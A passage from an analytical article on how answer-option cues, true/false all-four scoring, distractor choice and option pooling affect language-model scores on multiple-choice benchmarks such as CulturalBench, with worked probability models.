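| Eliminating false options | Spiders don't eat grass and rabbits don't eat mice |
| Naming a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | The question is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

All but the last of these strategies draw on skills that a science test might reasonably reward. Traces that used shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer on ARC, but no strategy predicted failure on MMLU. When a model tried to infer the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of successes and 9% of failures on ARC, and in 77% of successes and 13% of failures on MMLU.

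This striking contrast doesn't establish that models found the right answer by working out the question, because the correct option is itself a strong hint about the question. A model that chose the correct option for a poor reason, and then guessed the question from it, would often recover the original, whereas a model that chose a distractor seldom would.

The traces may also be a poor record of how the model chose. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. Models mostly kept their answers when asked to reason, and GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its trace more than 90% of the time. When the researchers tampered with the options, for instance by duplicating the correct one, models either changed their answer or mentioned the tampering. A model could pass the first two checks with a justification it composed after choosing. The researchers therefore treat the traces as "soft evidence".

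One of their examples comes closer to showing cause and effect. In an ARC question about what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which releases heat, the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because everything else belongs in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the bottle.

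The researchers also read traces for the same items with the question visible. Shallow cues still appeared, but usually after the model had solved the problem. For example, one model noted that some of the speeds offered for a turtle were too fast. This is the study's most direct evidence on whether models use cues when they don't need to, and it suggests that they use them mainly as a check. The evidence covers three models on selected items, and it depends on the traces accurately reflecting the models' reasoning.

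### BenchMarker's stricter definition of a shortcut

If models get some items right without the question by working out what it was, then counting every such success as a flaw overstates the problem. BenchMarker, published by Balepur and colleagues in February 2026, uses a narrower definition of a shortcut. Three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answer each item from the options alone and guess the missing question. The item has a shortcut only if the majority answer is correct and the guessed question does not match the original. GPT-5 judges the match, and it agreed with human judgements on 82% of a validation set.

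The stricter definition lowers the count on every one of the 12 benchmarks, though by very different amounts:

| Benchmark | Solved from the options alone | Solved, without a matching question |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% |
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% |
| ARC | 55% | 6% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 52% | 23% |
| MMLU | 49% | 9% |
| SuperGPQA | 27% | 10% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 22% | 20% |
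| All 12 benchmarks, items pooled | 49% | 12% |

TruthfulQA's 83% here comes from prompted models. It only happens to equal the score of Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier on the revised version.

BenchMarker's procedure can pass items that have shortcuts. The prompt asks for an answer, then an explanation, and only then the missing question, so the model may base its guess at the question on the option it chose. The guess also doesn't have to match the real question, as long as someone who knew the answer to one could probably answer the other. In an example from the BenchMarker paper, "soda can" is the only drink among options such as motor oil and styrofoam plates. A model that picked it for that reason could still guess afterwards that the question was about recycling, and the item would pass.

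Lucky guesses, by contrast, raise the count. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two of them would be right on about 16% of the items. Wherever they also failed to infer the question, BenchMarker would record a shortcut that didn't exist. AQuA's 22% and 20% are close to what guessing alone would produce. The rates are best read as rough estimates that depend heavily on how one treats question inference.

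Balepur and colleagues then checked whether the shortcuts affect scores when models see the question. If models used the shortcuts, they should score higher on items that contain them, but across all 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged about 77% both on those items and on the rest. Under the looser definition, they averaged 85% on items that models can solve from the options alone and 69% on the rest, but many of the items with higher scores may just be easy questions about familiar facts.

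Removing the shortcut items also left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. This is only modest evidence, because removing the same number of items at random didn't change the ranking either. But removing the shortcut items could have reordered models with close scores. GPT-5 led Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 0.4 points overall. About 12% of items had shortcuts, so removing them would have put Claude 4.5 Sonnet ahead if GPT-5's lead on those items had been much over 3 points.

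### The case against separable options

Chandak and colleagues think that the options can undermine a score whatever strategy the model used. They argue that people usually want to know whether a model can produce a correct answer to a question, but in a multiple-choice item, the model is shown that answer with several wrong ones and has to tell them apart. If a classifier can do this without the question, then it is a different task from producing an answer, and success at it doesn't show that the model could have answered without the options.

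They illustrate this with an MMLU-Pro item on which DeepSeek V3 picks the right option but answers incorrectly when it sees only the question. The model may have spotted the odd one out, or it may have calculated a rough answer and then recognised the right option. They consider the score doubtful in either case.

They accept, citing Balepur and Rudinger, that a model doesn't necessarily exploit the options when it also sees the question. So the disagreement is mostly about what a score is for. Reconstructing a question from four possible answers takes knowledge and skill, so a model that does it isn't cheating in any ordinary sense. But someone who asks a chatbot what to wear to an Eid celebration doesn't supply four outfits that include the right one. That skill doesn't help them, and a score that includes it is a less reliable guide to the answer they will get.

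This objection is persuasive for absolute scores. An accuracy of 85% on separable options is not enough to show that a model "knows 85% of the material". However, separability can't be used to estimate how far off the score is. Subtracting choices-only accuracy from ordinary accuracy doesn't measure knowledge either, since a model may know the answers to items it could have solved without the question. The contrast set and BenchMarker's unchanged ranking support using multiple choice to compare models, although rankings can still change when models answer freely.

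### Why question inference can't excuse the embedding rule

According to the question-inference defence, the system works out the missing question from the options and then answers it using the knowledge the question was meant to test. If it does both, the item still tests much of what it was designed to test, even with the question hidden.

The embedding-similarity heuristic doesn't infer a question, so it has none that could match the original. Inferring a question requires looking at the options together, because what they have in common reveals the subject. For example, four kinds of tattoo suggest a question about decorating skin. The heuristic computes the similarity between "India" and "henna tattoos" without using the other three options, and would get the same number if those were festivals or train stations. It compares the options only to find the one with the highest similarity.

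By BenchMarker's definition, every item that the rule solves would therefore count as a shortcut. The rule solves 496 of the 1,227 public items, while random guessing would solve about 307. Inference can't explain the surplus of 189.

A language model might well infer the question from the same options and the country's name. That would justify the model's success, but it wouldn't show that the item is sound. Suppose GPT-5 saw the four tattoos with the word "India", guessed that the question was about temporary skin decoration and picked henna. BenchMarker would clear the item, because it examines how a few strong models reached their answers. A weaker model could still use the similarity between henna and India.

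The better defence of the rule is that association with a country is itself a kind of cultural knowledge, at least on items that ask what is typical there.

### Do language models rely on the country's name?

No published study seems to have tested whether language models answer cultural questions by relying on similarity between the country's name and the options. The best published score on CulturalBench's multiple-choice form, 89.6% by OpenAI's o1, limits how much such reliance could explain. Even if o1 were right on every item that the rule solves, it would have to answer about 83% of the remaining items correctly, where the rule doesn't help.

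A model could still use the rule as a fallback when it doesn't know the answer. If the rule works as well on those items as on the others, a model that knows a share *p* of the answers scores

*a* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.404

instead of *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.25. For o1's 89.6%, *p* would be about 83% with the fallback and 86% with blind guessing, a small difference. For a model that scores 50%, *p* would be 16% with the fallback and 33% without it. The cue could therefore distort the scores of weak models considerably while hardly affecting the best ones.

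A drop in accuracy after deleting the country's name would not show whether the test is flawed, because the deletion removes both the cue and the information about which country the question concerns. According to *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, CulturalBench has no version without the country, unlike NormAd, another cultural benchmark. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* made such a version of CulturalBench by removing the names automatically.

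The most relevant study of how models use a named country is *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026). Its 9,261 everyday scenarios, written from guides to customs in 75 countries, each offer two possible actions. In one set in Indonesia, a host receives a wrapped present and can either open it right away or set it aside. Naming the country raised accuracy from 69.9% to 75.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 77.8% to 83.7% for Gemma 3 12B and from 75.9% to 87.3% for Qwen 3.5 27B. Embedding similarity would probably help little here, since neither action in the Indonesian example sounds more Indonesian than the other. The gains suggest that models can use a country's name to retrieve a custom, not just to match words to places.

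Arif and colleagues also show a way to trace what a model relies on internally. They added a false statement about the local custom to each scenario, which led the models to give mostly wrong advice. They then blocked the models from attending to that statement while composing their answers. The share of Gemma's answers that fitted the real custom rose from 14.2% to 66.5%, close to the 68.0% it reached when no custom was stated. Gemma's knowledge was intact, but the false statement had overridden it. A similar experiment on CulturalBench could block attention between the country's name and the options while leaving attention between the name and the stem.

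A contrast set would be simpler, as long as both questions in a pair concern the same country, as in the test proposed earlier. If one question asked about Greece and the other about Mexico, with oregano and epazote as the options, the embedding rule could get both right by matching each herb to its country. CulturalBench has so few questions per country that searching it would probably turn up few pairs, so people would have to write a second question for existing options. For the Dutch item, the second question could ask how most people get around town. A model that relies on association should do much better on that question than on the original one about unusual behaviour.

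Existing results could hint at whether a model relies on similarity to the country's name. If it doesn't, it should pick the closest of the three distractors in about a third of its errors. A model that is right on 60% of the 1,227 public items makes about 490 errors, enough to measure that share to within roughly four points. A share near one third would be good evidence that the model isn't falling back on similarity. A higher share would not prove that it is, since the closest distractor may also be the most plausible for other reasons.

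## Asking about each option separately: what true/false scoring fixes

To address cues in the options, Chiu and colleagues made a second version of their benchmark, CulturalBench-Hard, which turns each item into four true/false questions. In one item, the question is what Singaporeans often add to the end of a sentence to show exasperation. The model receives this question with one proposed answer, such as "yah", and labels that answer true or false. It judges "yo", "eh" and "leh" the same way, each without the other three options shown. The model gets credit for the item only if all four judgements are right, a rule known as all-four scoring.

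Random guessing gets all four true/false judgements right 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of the time, compared with 25% on the multiple-choice form. The true/false format also removes every cue that depends on comparing options, because the model sees only one at a time. For example, it can't pick the kurta pajama for being unlike the suit, the jeans and the sports kit.

### Scores on the two forms

OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6% on the multiple-choice form and 61.4% on the true/false form, a drop of 28 points. Across all the models Chiu and colleagues tested, true/false scores ranged from 28.7% to 61.5%. They report human accuracy of 92.4% on both forms.

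Newer scores are scarce. *x1* (2026), a study of models that choose which language to reason in, reports up to 81.3% on CulturalBench for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and 82.0% for a version trained to make that choice. Scores that high almost certainly come from the multiple-choice form. Wizwand's *cultural reasoning*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists best scores of 89.2% on CulturalBench and 47.0% on CulturalBench-Hard. It credits the 47.0% to the method in *C-Mining* (2026), which finds raw material for synthetic training data about cultures.

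Neither beats o1. The 61.4% figure comes from a 2024 model, and nobody seems to have published CulturalBench-Hard scores for the strongest models released since. In April 2026, Branco and colleagues still gave the original range of 28.7% to 61.5% for frontier models.

The human score calls for more caution than the models' scores. Two separate tests are unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point, so the 92.4% most likely comes from one set of votes, which annotators cast when they checked the items. Those annotators could mark several options, but they saw all four together, while a model taking the true/false version judges each option without seeing the others.

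The same votes decided which items stayed in the benchmark. If human accuracy is the share of votes for the adopted answer, it had to be at least 80%, because every item needed four of five votes. An average of 92.4% would mean annotators were unanimous on about 62% of the items and split four to one on the rest.

Nobody knows how people would do on isolated statements. If they judged each one correctly 92.4% of the time, with independent errors, they would get all four right on 73% of the items. The gap between people and o1 would then be about 12 points instead of 31.

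### Does the drop reveal guessing?

Chiu and colleagues interpret the lower true/false scores as a sign that models had been guessing or using heuristics on the multiple-choice form. Lucky guesses can explain only a small part of the drop. If o1 guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know an answer, luck adds about 3.5 points to its multiple-choice score. With the same knowledge and coin flips for the rest, it would score 87% on the true/false form.

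Adding the country-name cue makes little difference to this. Used as a fallback, the embedding-similarity heuristic would account for about 7 points of o1's score. Even if the true/false format removed all 7, about 21 points of the drop would remain.

Stricter scoring can produce a drop this large even if the model never guesses. A system that judges single statements correctly 88.5% of the time gets all four right about 61% of the time if its errors are independent. An accuracy of 88.5% is about one percentage point below o1's multiple-choice score.

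The bell-curve model used earlier for the embedding rule shows how the two scores can come from the same knowledge. Imagine a system that has a sense of how well each answer fits the question. On average, correct options score *d* standard deviations higher than distractors. With *d* = 2.4, picking the best-fitting of four options is right 89.6% of the time. For true/false questions, the system needs a cut-off *t*, measured from the distractors' average, above which it answers "true". All four judgements are right if the three distractors fall below the cut-off and the correct option lies above it:

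P(all four right) = Φ(*t*)³ × Φ(*d* − *t*)

The best cut-off is about 1.6 standard deviations, which gives 67%. A slightly lenient cut-off of 1.2 gives 61.4%, o1's actual score. So a system that uses no shortcut can lose 23 points from the change of format alone, with no change in its knowledge, and all 28 if its cut-off is slightly too lenient.

The drop combines two effects, and the conversion that Balepur and colleagues used in 2024 to compare true/false verdicts with multiple-choice accuracy helps separate them. It gives partial credit: a model that accepts the correct option and one distractor gets 0.5, where all-four scoring would give it nothing. The imaginary system with a cut-off of 1.2 would get these scores:

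| Way of scoring the same system | Score (model calculation) |
|---|---|
| Picks the best-fitting of four options | 89.6% |
| Single true/false judgements | 88.5% |
| True/false judgements converted to the four-way scale | 76% |
| All four judgements right | 61.4% |

About 13 of the 28 points are lost because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record how well each option fits, and the other 15 because the scoring gives no credit unless all four verdicts are correct. Neither loss is due to answer-option artefacts.

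The calculation shows that the drop alone isn't evidence of guessing, but it doesn't show that o1 works this way. O1's accuracy on single statements, reported separately for correct options and distractors, would be better evidence. One could then convert its judgements to the four-way scale and see how much of the drop remains.

Scores can fall far when only the marking changes, as a test in another field shows. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports results on 615 questions under a standard rule and a stricter "Complete Answer" rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% under the standard rule and 49.6% under the stricter one. GPT-4.1 fell from 80.7% to 32.4%.

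### Models that give every option the same verdict

True/false questions have their own problem, because a model may favour answering "true" or "false". *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence. Native annotators from 20 countries filled in 100 question templates with local content, producing 1,977 multiple-choice scenarios in English and a local language. For each scenario, the researchers wrote one true statement using the correct option and one false statement using a distractor.

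On average, 21 models judged 65.8% of single statements correctly but got both statements right in only 36.6% of pairs. Elsetohy and colleagues conclude that shallow response tendencies inflate the accuracy on single statements.

Their percentages show those tendencies. Since one statement in each pair is true and the other false, a model that gets exactly one right has given both the same verdict. The share of such pairs is twice the difference between the two published accuracies. In the other pairs that the model did not get fully right, both verdicts were wrong.

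| Models | Single statements right | Both right | Same verdict on both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 78.4% | 62.1% | 33% | 5% |
| Standard models | 71.7% | 48.4% | 47% | 5% |
| Open-weight models | 56.6% | 18.2% | 77% | 5% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The open-weight models score worse than random guessing on pairs because they give the true statement and the false one the same verdict about three times in four. When their verdicts differ, they are right 18 times for every 5 times they are wrong. A multiple-choice question would give them credit for that knowledge by forcing a choice, whereas the paired score mostly measures how often they give the two statements different verdicts.

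"Inflate" is therefore slightly misleading. A model that always answers "true" gets 50% on single statements, which is exactly chance. Accuracy on single statements looks respectable mainly to readers who forget that baseline.

*Macaron* is especially relevant to the country-name rule because Elsetohy and colleagues asked annotators for distractors that are plausible within the same culture, so that nobody could solve an item by ruling out foreign options. Association with the country should help little on such items. Scores were still 29 points lower on pairs than on single statements, so a drop of this kind can't measure how much models had relied on association.

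*CultureForest* (2026) uses all-four scoring on 5,378 items about customs in 53 countries and regions. The 14 leading models it tested scored between 91.5% and 96.3% on the multiple-choice form, but between 25.0% and 53.3% when they had to judge all four options correctly. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini fell from 80.4% to 0.5%, and Mistral 7B from 82.3% to 3.5%. Both scored below the 6.25% expected from random guessing. A check of the errors showed that badly formatted answers did not cause the drop.

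Two models that choose correctly four times in five clearly have some ability to compare the options. To score near zero when judging each option separately, they must be making the same kind of mistake on almost every item, such as accepting a distractor along with the correct option. *CultureForest* is well suited to provoking this mistake because each item rests on three customs and its options respect different combinations of them, so a wrong option can be partly right.

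The bell-curve model supports this explanation. In that model, a system that scores 94% on multiple choice could reach about 75% on all-four scoring with the best cut-off, far above what any of the leading models achieved. Their cut-offs may be in the wrong place for these items. GPT-5.2 had nearly the lowest multiple-choice score in its group, 92.4%, but the highest all-four score. Llama 3.3 70B scored higher on multiple choice, 96.0%, but only 31.4% on all-four scoring.

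Greater knowledge of customs doesn't guarantee a better all-four score either. *CultureForest* also tested models' knowledge of each custom. To pass, a model had to accept a statement of the custom and reject its negation, so it couldn't pass by always answering "true". GPT-5.2 passed less often than the other leading models it was compared with, though it applied its knowledge most effectively.

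### What happens to the country-name rule

Chiu and colleagues expected the true/false format to stop heuristics such as picking the option whose embedding is closest to that of the country's name. Whether the format stops them depends on what the system can remember from one question to the next.

A system that collects all four questions before answering can still use similarity with almost no loss of accuracy. It can compute the four similarities as before, mark the closest option true and the others false, and get all four right whenever the closest option is the only correct one. Its accuracy on items with a single right answer stays at about 40%. It always fails the 142 items with several right answers because it marks only one option true. Its overall score would therefore be 37% or 38%, well above the 28.7% of the weakest language model in Chiu and colleagues' results.

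The protection therefore comes from asking the questions separately. Language models normally get each one in its own prompt, so they can't compare them. A similarity rule under the same restriction has to answer "true" whenever an option's similarity to the country's name is above a fixed threshold, whatever the other options are.

The formula for all-four accuracy applies here too, this time with the gap of 0.52 standard deviations that would produce 40% on multiple choice. The best threshold lies about 0.86 standard deviations above the distractors' average. It accepts 37% of the correct options and rejects 80.5% of the distractors, so the rule gets

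0.805³ × 0.37 ≈ 19%

of the items right. This is a model calculation, and nobody seems to have run the rule on CulturalBench-Hard.

The fair baseline for the rule is the best blind guesser, who does better than the 6.25% expected from coin flips. Someone who answers "true" at random with probability *q* gets all four options right with probability *q*(1 − *q*)³. A guesser who knows that one option in four is correct can set *q* = 1/4, which maximizes this probability at 10.5%. Against that baseline, the rule's lead falls from 15 points on the multiple-choice form to about 9 on the true/false form, though its score is still nearly twice the guesser's.

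The other simple model, in which a fifth of the items reveal the answer, gives almost the same result. A high threshold would accept "Japanese" for Japan and reject French and Spanish. If the rule also accepts a few other options at random, it gets about 21% of the items right.

Both figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that one threshold suits every item. Similarities probably vary with the country and the subject. This doesn't affect comparisons within an item, but it pushes all four options above or below a fixed threshold together. If half of the variation in similarity is shared by an item's four options, the best single threshold gets only about 11% of items right, hardly more than blind guessing.

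So all-four scoring probably removes most of the benefit of this rule for a system that can't compare the questions. Anyone could measure the remaining benefit by trying different thresholds on the similarities of the 4,908 public options.

Cues within a single option are harder to remove. If correct options are longer or more hedged than distractors, a model can still detect this when it sees them one at a time. How much true/false scoring helps therefore depends on whether a benchmark's cues lie within single options or in comparisons between them. In Balepur and colleagues' experiments on ARC and MMLU, models did better with the question and one option than with all four options and no question. Llama 2 did better on HellaSwag with the four options alone, so hiding the other options there removes information that helped the model more than the question did.

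### Items with several right answers

Models tested on CulturalBench averaged 20.9% on true/false items with several right answers and 49.6% on items with one. Chiu and colleagues think models tend to settle on a single typical answer. On the question about which utensils people in China use, for example, a model would accept chopsticks and reject the spoon.

Their explanation fits the scores. A model that accepts exactly one statement per item can do well on ordinary items but must fail every item with two or more true statements. Multiple choice often hides this pattern because it normally requires choosing only one option. The true/false form tests whether a model can identify the limits of acceptable behaviour, which the original form mostly can't test.

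Another explanation is the voting rule, since an answer that only three of the five annotators accepted would presumably count as false. Such borderline answers are probably more common on questions with several acceptable answers. A model that accepts one of them is marked wrong on the whole question, even though it agrees with most of the annotators.

The errors could show which of the two explanations is right. If models settle on one answer, they should mostly fail by rejecting true statements, and should usually accept exactly one statement per question. If borderline answers are the problem, models should fail by accepting statements that some annotators also accepted.

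These items explain little of the overall drop in either case. They make up 8.4% of the benchmark, and leaving them out would raise the average true/false score by only about 2.4 points.

Borderline answers are also a problem for items with one right answer. *CultureForest* distinguishes customs that people must never break from those they may break in some situations, giving the example that chopsticks are customary in China but a fork is fine in a steakhouse. Each of its items includes at least one strict custom, but a wrong option might break only a lenient one. It is debatable whether such an option is "inappropriate", even though the best of the four options is usually clear. A true/false question has to be answered one way or the other, even when people from the country might say "it depends".

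### Agreement with a known standard

The best test of a scoring method is whether it gives credit for the questions the model can answer. Chandak and colleagues ran this test on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose free-form answers a program can check. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, answer problems from the hardest level in several formats. They then measured how well the results in each format agreed with the program's verdicts on the model's free-form answers. They used Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

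Judging each option separately, with credit only if every judgement was right, reached 0.43, compared with 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice. In 85% of its errors, ordinary multiple choice gave credit for problems that the model couldn't solve without options. Separate judgements were clearly better, but still a poor guide to individual problems.

Accuracy alone would not have shown this. The model scored about 50% judging the options separately and about 52% on answer matching, in which a second model checks its free answers against a reference. With scores so close to one half, a π of 0.43 means that separate judgements and the program disagree on roughly 28% of the problems. The two kinds of error are about equally common and cancel out in the total, so a benchmark could report nearly the right score while misjudging the model on more than a quarter of the problems.

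## Better wrong answers, pooled options and open questions

True/false scoring leaves the wording of the options unchanged, so any cue within a single option remains. Other fixes change the distractors, mix the options of several questions or remove the options. Each could weaken the rule that picks the option closest to the country's name, but each has its own drawbacks.

### Wrong answers from the same part of the world

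If all the distractors in CulturalBench were customs of the country in question, the rule could no longer succeed by avoiding foreign or generic options. Distractors based on a neighbouring country's customs should have some of the same effect.

*Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of distractors matters in a related task. The researchers gave six models that accept images 21,100 photographs, 100 from each of 211 countries, and asked which country each one came from. In one version, the distractors were four countries drawn at random. In another, they were bordering countries, plus some added by hand for their cultural similarity. A third version had no options.

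| Region | No options | Similar countries | Random countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Africa | 31.9% | 54.3% | 78.9% |
| Western Europe | 30.9% | 57.9% | 77.5% |
| South America | 20.4% | 70.9% | 68.7% |
| Central America | 11.1% | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Overall | 27.7% | 63.1% | 76.1% |

Drawing distractors from similar countries lowered average accuracy by 13 points. Chance is 20% with four random distractors, so guessing explains little of the 76.1% accuracy, which is still 70% after correcting for chance.

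In Central and South America, however, neighbouring countries were no harder to rule out than random ones. This may be because models answering without options named the United States, India and Brazil far too often, and placed many photographs from rural South America in India. A list of neighbours leaves out India, the wrong answer the model would have been most likely to choose. Benchmark authors could therefore ask several models the question without options and use their most common wrong answers as distractors. This would make the test unusually hard for those models, so the authors should leave them out of any ranking.

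A second study, *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reverses the CulturalBench question by naming a custom and asking which country it comes from. The study collected 2,348 customs from 49 countries, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice. The options were the right country, another country from the same region, two from other regions, "universal" and "none of the above".

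GPT-5.4 chose the same-region country for 11.2% of the customs and one of the two distant countries for 11.7%. Since there were two distant countries and only one nearby, the rate per country was 11.2% for the nearby one and an average of 5.9% for each distant one. All 21 models chose the nearby country more often per country, by a factor of 1.8 to 3.5. Liang and colleagues instead subtract the combined rate for both distant countries from the nearby rate, which gives −0.5 points for GPT-5.4 and makes distance appear to have no effect.

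So a distractor from the same region adds about as much difficulty as two from elsewhere. But both studies used country names as options, so their results show how well models tell countries apart and only suggest what would happen if the options were customs. One could test this by applying the country-name rule to the same cultural questions twice, once with distractors from nearby countries and once with distractors from distant ones.

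### Written distractors and the cues they bring

Two recent benchmarks specify how to draw distractors from nearby cultures. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about the Igbo, a people of about 30 million in southern Nigeria, for *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* The distractors include Western defaults, generalisations about Africa as a whole, and "ethnolinguistic substitutions", which presumably means customs of another ethnic group. A model's wrong choice then shows what kind of mistake it made.

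The substitutions should be the most effective wrong answers against the country-name rule, because Yoruba and Igbo customs are both Nigerian. The rule might recover some accuracy if it used the word "Igbo" instead of "Nigeria". Western defaults do little against either version of the rule.

Wording can also make wrong answers easy to spot. One question concerns a proverb about sharing first with the extended family and then within the household. The Western distractor calls for resources to be "strictly" divided equally for the sake of "absolute" egalitarianism. Item-writing guides have warned against absolute words for decades. With English prompts, Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0% on these questions, and AfriqueQwen 14B, a model trained on African data, scored 99.5%. Such scores mean either that the models know Igbo culture very well or that the wrong answers are easy to spot.

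Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, describe a stricter recipe for ArabPref, which has 992 questions about 22 Arab countries in both English and Arabic. They had a language model rewrite the options under these rules:

- One distractor describes the opposite of the correct behaviour.
- The other two reflect what people do in other Arab countries in the same area of life, such as greetings or alcohol.
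- No option names a country.
- Neutral wording replaces adjectives such as "modern" and "traditional".
- Options describe what people do, without comments such as "regarded as disrespectful".

They also replaced a distractor whenever the cosine similarity between any two options exceeded 0.80. The best model they tested, Qwen3.6-Plus, scored 80.5% in English.

The rules on wording should remove several cues that a model could detect in a single option. But the rule about opposites creates a new cue. If one distractor always contradicts the correct option, a test-taker can look for two options that contradict each other and guess between them. When the pair is easy to recognise, this raises the chance of success from 25% to 50% without reading the question. Replacing one foreign custom with the opposite of the other would create a second contradictory pair and remove this advantage.

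The rewriting prompt could also introduce differences in wording between the correct option and the distractors, because it tells the model to revise the distractors but leave the correct option unchanged unless necessary. A trained classifier might pick up these differences even if they are too subtle for a reader to notice.

Nearby distractors are also more likely to be true. A custom that guidebooks list under Jordan may be just as common in Syria. ArabPref's annotators found enough such cases that the team cut some questions to three options. CulturalBench's annotators may mark several answers, so their existing votes could be used to screen for such distractors. For example, an author could reject any distractor that more than one of the five annotators marked.

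The same problem has affected repairs to benchmarks outside cultural testing. Balepur and colleagues' BenchMarker audit compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, which has extra distractors written by a language model. The share of items with a distractor that was actually correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles. The correct option is "zero", and the model added "does not change" as a distractor.

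Items with two right answers limit the score that even a perfectly informed model can expect. If 22% of items have two right answers and the model picks the scored one half the time, it gets 78% + 22%/2 = 89%. If 10% do, it gets 95%. So lower scores on a repaired benchmark don't by themselves show that it has become a better test.

The share of items with implausible distractors also rose, from 7% to 17%. GoldenSwag had fewer items with several right answers than HellaSwag, but more with grammatical mismatches between question and options (79% against 68%). Balepur and colleagues then gave three language models TruthfulQA items with a list of the items' writing errors, and asked for corrected versions. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new error. Language models made all these judgements, and they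 agree only moderately with human experts, so the direction of each change is more trustworthy than its size.

### Pooling the options of several questions

Answer pooling makes a test harder without requiring new questions or options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) merges the options from several questions about the same passage, image or topic into one list. The model must choose an answer to each question from this list, using each option at most once. An option that was a poor answer to its own question may be a plausible answer to another.

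Suppose a group has *N* questions and its pool has *M* different options. A guesser has *M* choices for the first question, *M* − 1 for the second, and so on, so the probability of getting the whole group right is

(*M* − *N*)!/*M*!

Pooling the options from five four-option questions gives 20 options to choose from. The chance of guessing a single question correctly falls from 25% to 5%. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 ways to assign a different option to each question, so the chance of guessing all five correctly is about 5 in 10 million, compared with (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, in ordinary multiple choice.

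These figures apply only to blind guessing. Pooling works only if the options are hard to sort by question. If one question asks for a date and another for a dish, anyone can sort the options back into their original sets, and the chance of guessing correctly returns to 25% per question.

Eltahir and colleagues call the difference between a model's ordinary and pooled accuracy its "elimination credit", because they attribute it to how easily the model can rule out the original distractors. They argue that a model that recognises the right answer should find it whether the options are separate or pooled. On QuALITY, a test about long passages, the credit ranged from 0.03 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, to 0.24 for Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. Pooling also changed some rankings. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 3.5 points ahead of Gemma 3 12B with separate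 options and about 2 points behind with pooled ones, though the second difference is within the variation between two random groupings.

A pooled prompt is longer and more complicated, so the format itself might lower accuracy. To test this, Eltahir and colleagues kept the questions, the correct answers and the length of the list, but replaced all the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups. All 11 text models scored at least as well on QuALITY as they had with ordinary multiple choice, so length alone can't explain the losses. But answers about a different passage are easy to reject, which could hide a modest drop in accuracy caused by the format.

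The term "elimination credit" is also narrower than the evidence supports. The credit is best understood as a measure of how much a score depends on having only a few alternatives. In the bell-curve model used earlier, a system picks the option that seems to fit best and never eliminates anything. If all 19 wrong options in the pool were as tempting as the original three, a system that scores 95.5% with four options would get about 85%, and one that scores 70.4% would get about 39%. Weaker systems lose more just because there are more options to confuse with the right one. The real losses are smaller, presumably because many of the borrowed options are not very tempting.

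Pooling did not make scores depend more on the passage. When Eltahir and colleagues removed the passages from QuALITY, models lost 56% of their accuracy on ordinary questions and 49% on pooled ones.

### Pools for a single country

Cultural questions are naturally grouped by country. When a group's options are pooled, the country-name rule ranks them the same way for every question. With four options for one question, the rule takes the top-ranked option as the answer. In a pool of 20, it might identify options that are typical of the country, but closeness to the country's name doesn't indicate which question each option answers.

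The bell-curve model gives a rough estimate of the effect of pooling. Suppose five questions share one pool of options, and the gap between correct options and distractors is the one that lets the rule score 40% on ordinary items. The five options closest to the country's name would include about 38% of the correct ones. If the rule assigned those five options to the questions at random, it would answer about 8% correctly, compared with 5% for blind guessing. Its lead over guessing would shrink from 15 points on ordinary items to less than 3.

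BLEnD would show the contrast even more clearly, since each of its distractors comes from a different country. Suppose a model can recognise every South Korean answer but knows nothing else about South Korea. It would score 100% on ordinary four-option items. If five questions shared a pool of 20 options, it could narrow the pool to the five South Korean answers, but it would have to guess which answer belongs to which question and would get one in five right on average.

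Both calculations depend on the questions having the same topic. If a pool mixes a question about birthday food with one about greetings, a model can sort the options by topic and choose the most South Korean one in each set, so the country's name is as useful as before. A good pool would contain only food questions, for instance, with seaweed soup and rice cakes each right for one question and wrong for another.

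The smaller CulturalBench set is poorly suited to pooling options because a typical region has only one or two questions on each topic. Some correct answers also recur, as in the two Malaysian items about giving and receiving things politely. Pooling would merge the two copies of the answer, and a model that may use each option only once could not get both questions right. Anyone pooling the options would have to put such items in separate groups and have people check whether any other option in a pool also answers a question.

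Eltahir and colleagues did not try pooling options by country. The eight benchmarks they converted cover subjects such as reading comprehension, medicine and video, and none tests knowledge of customs.

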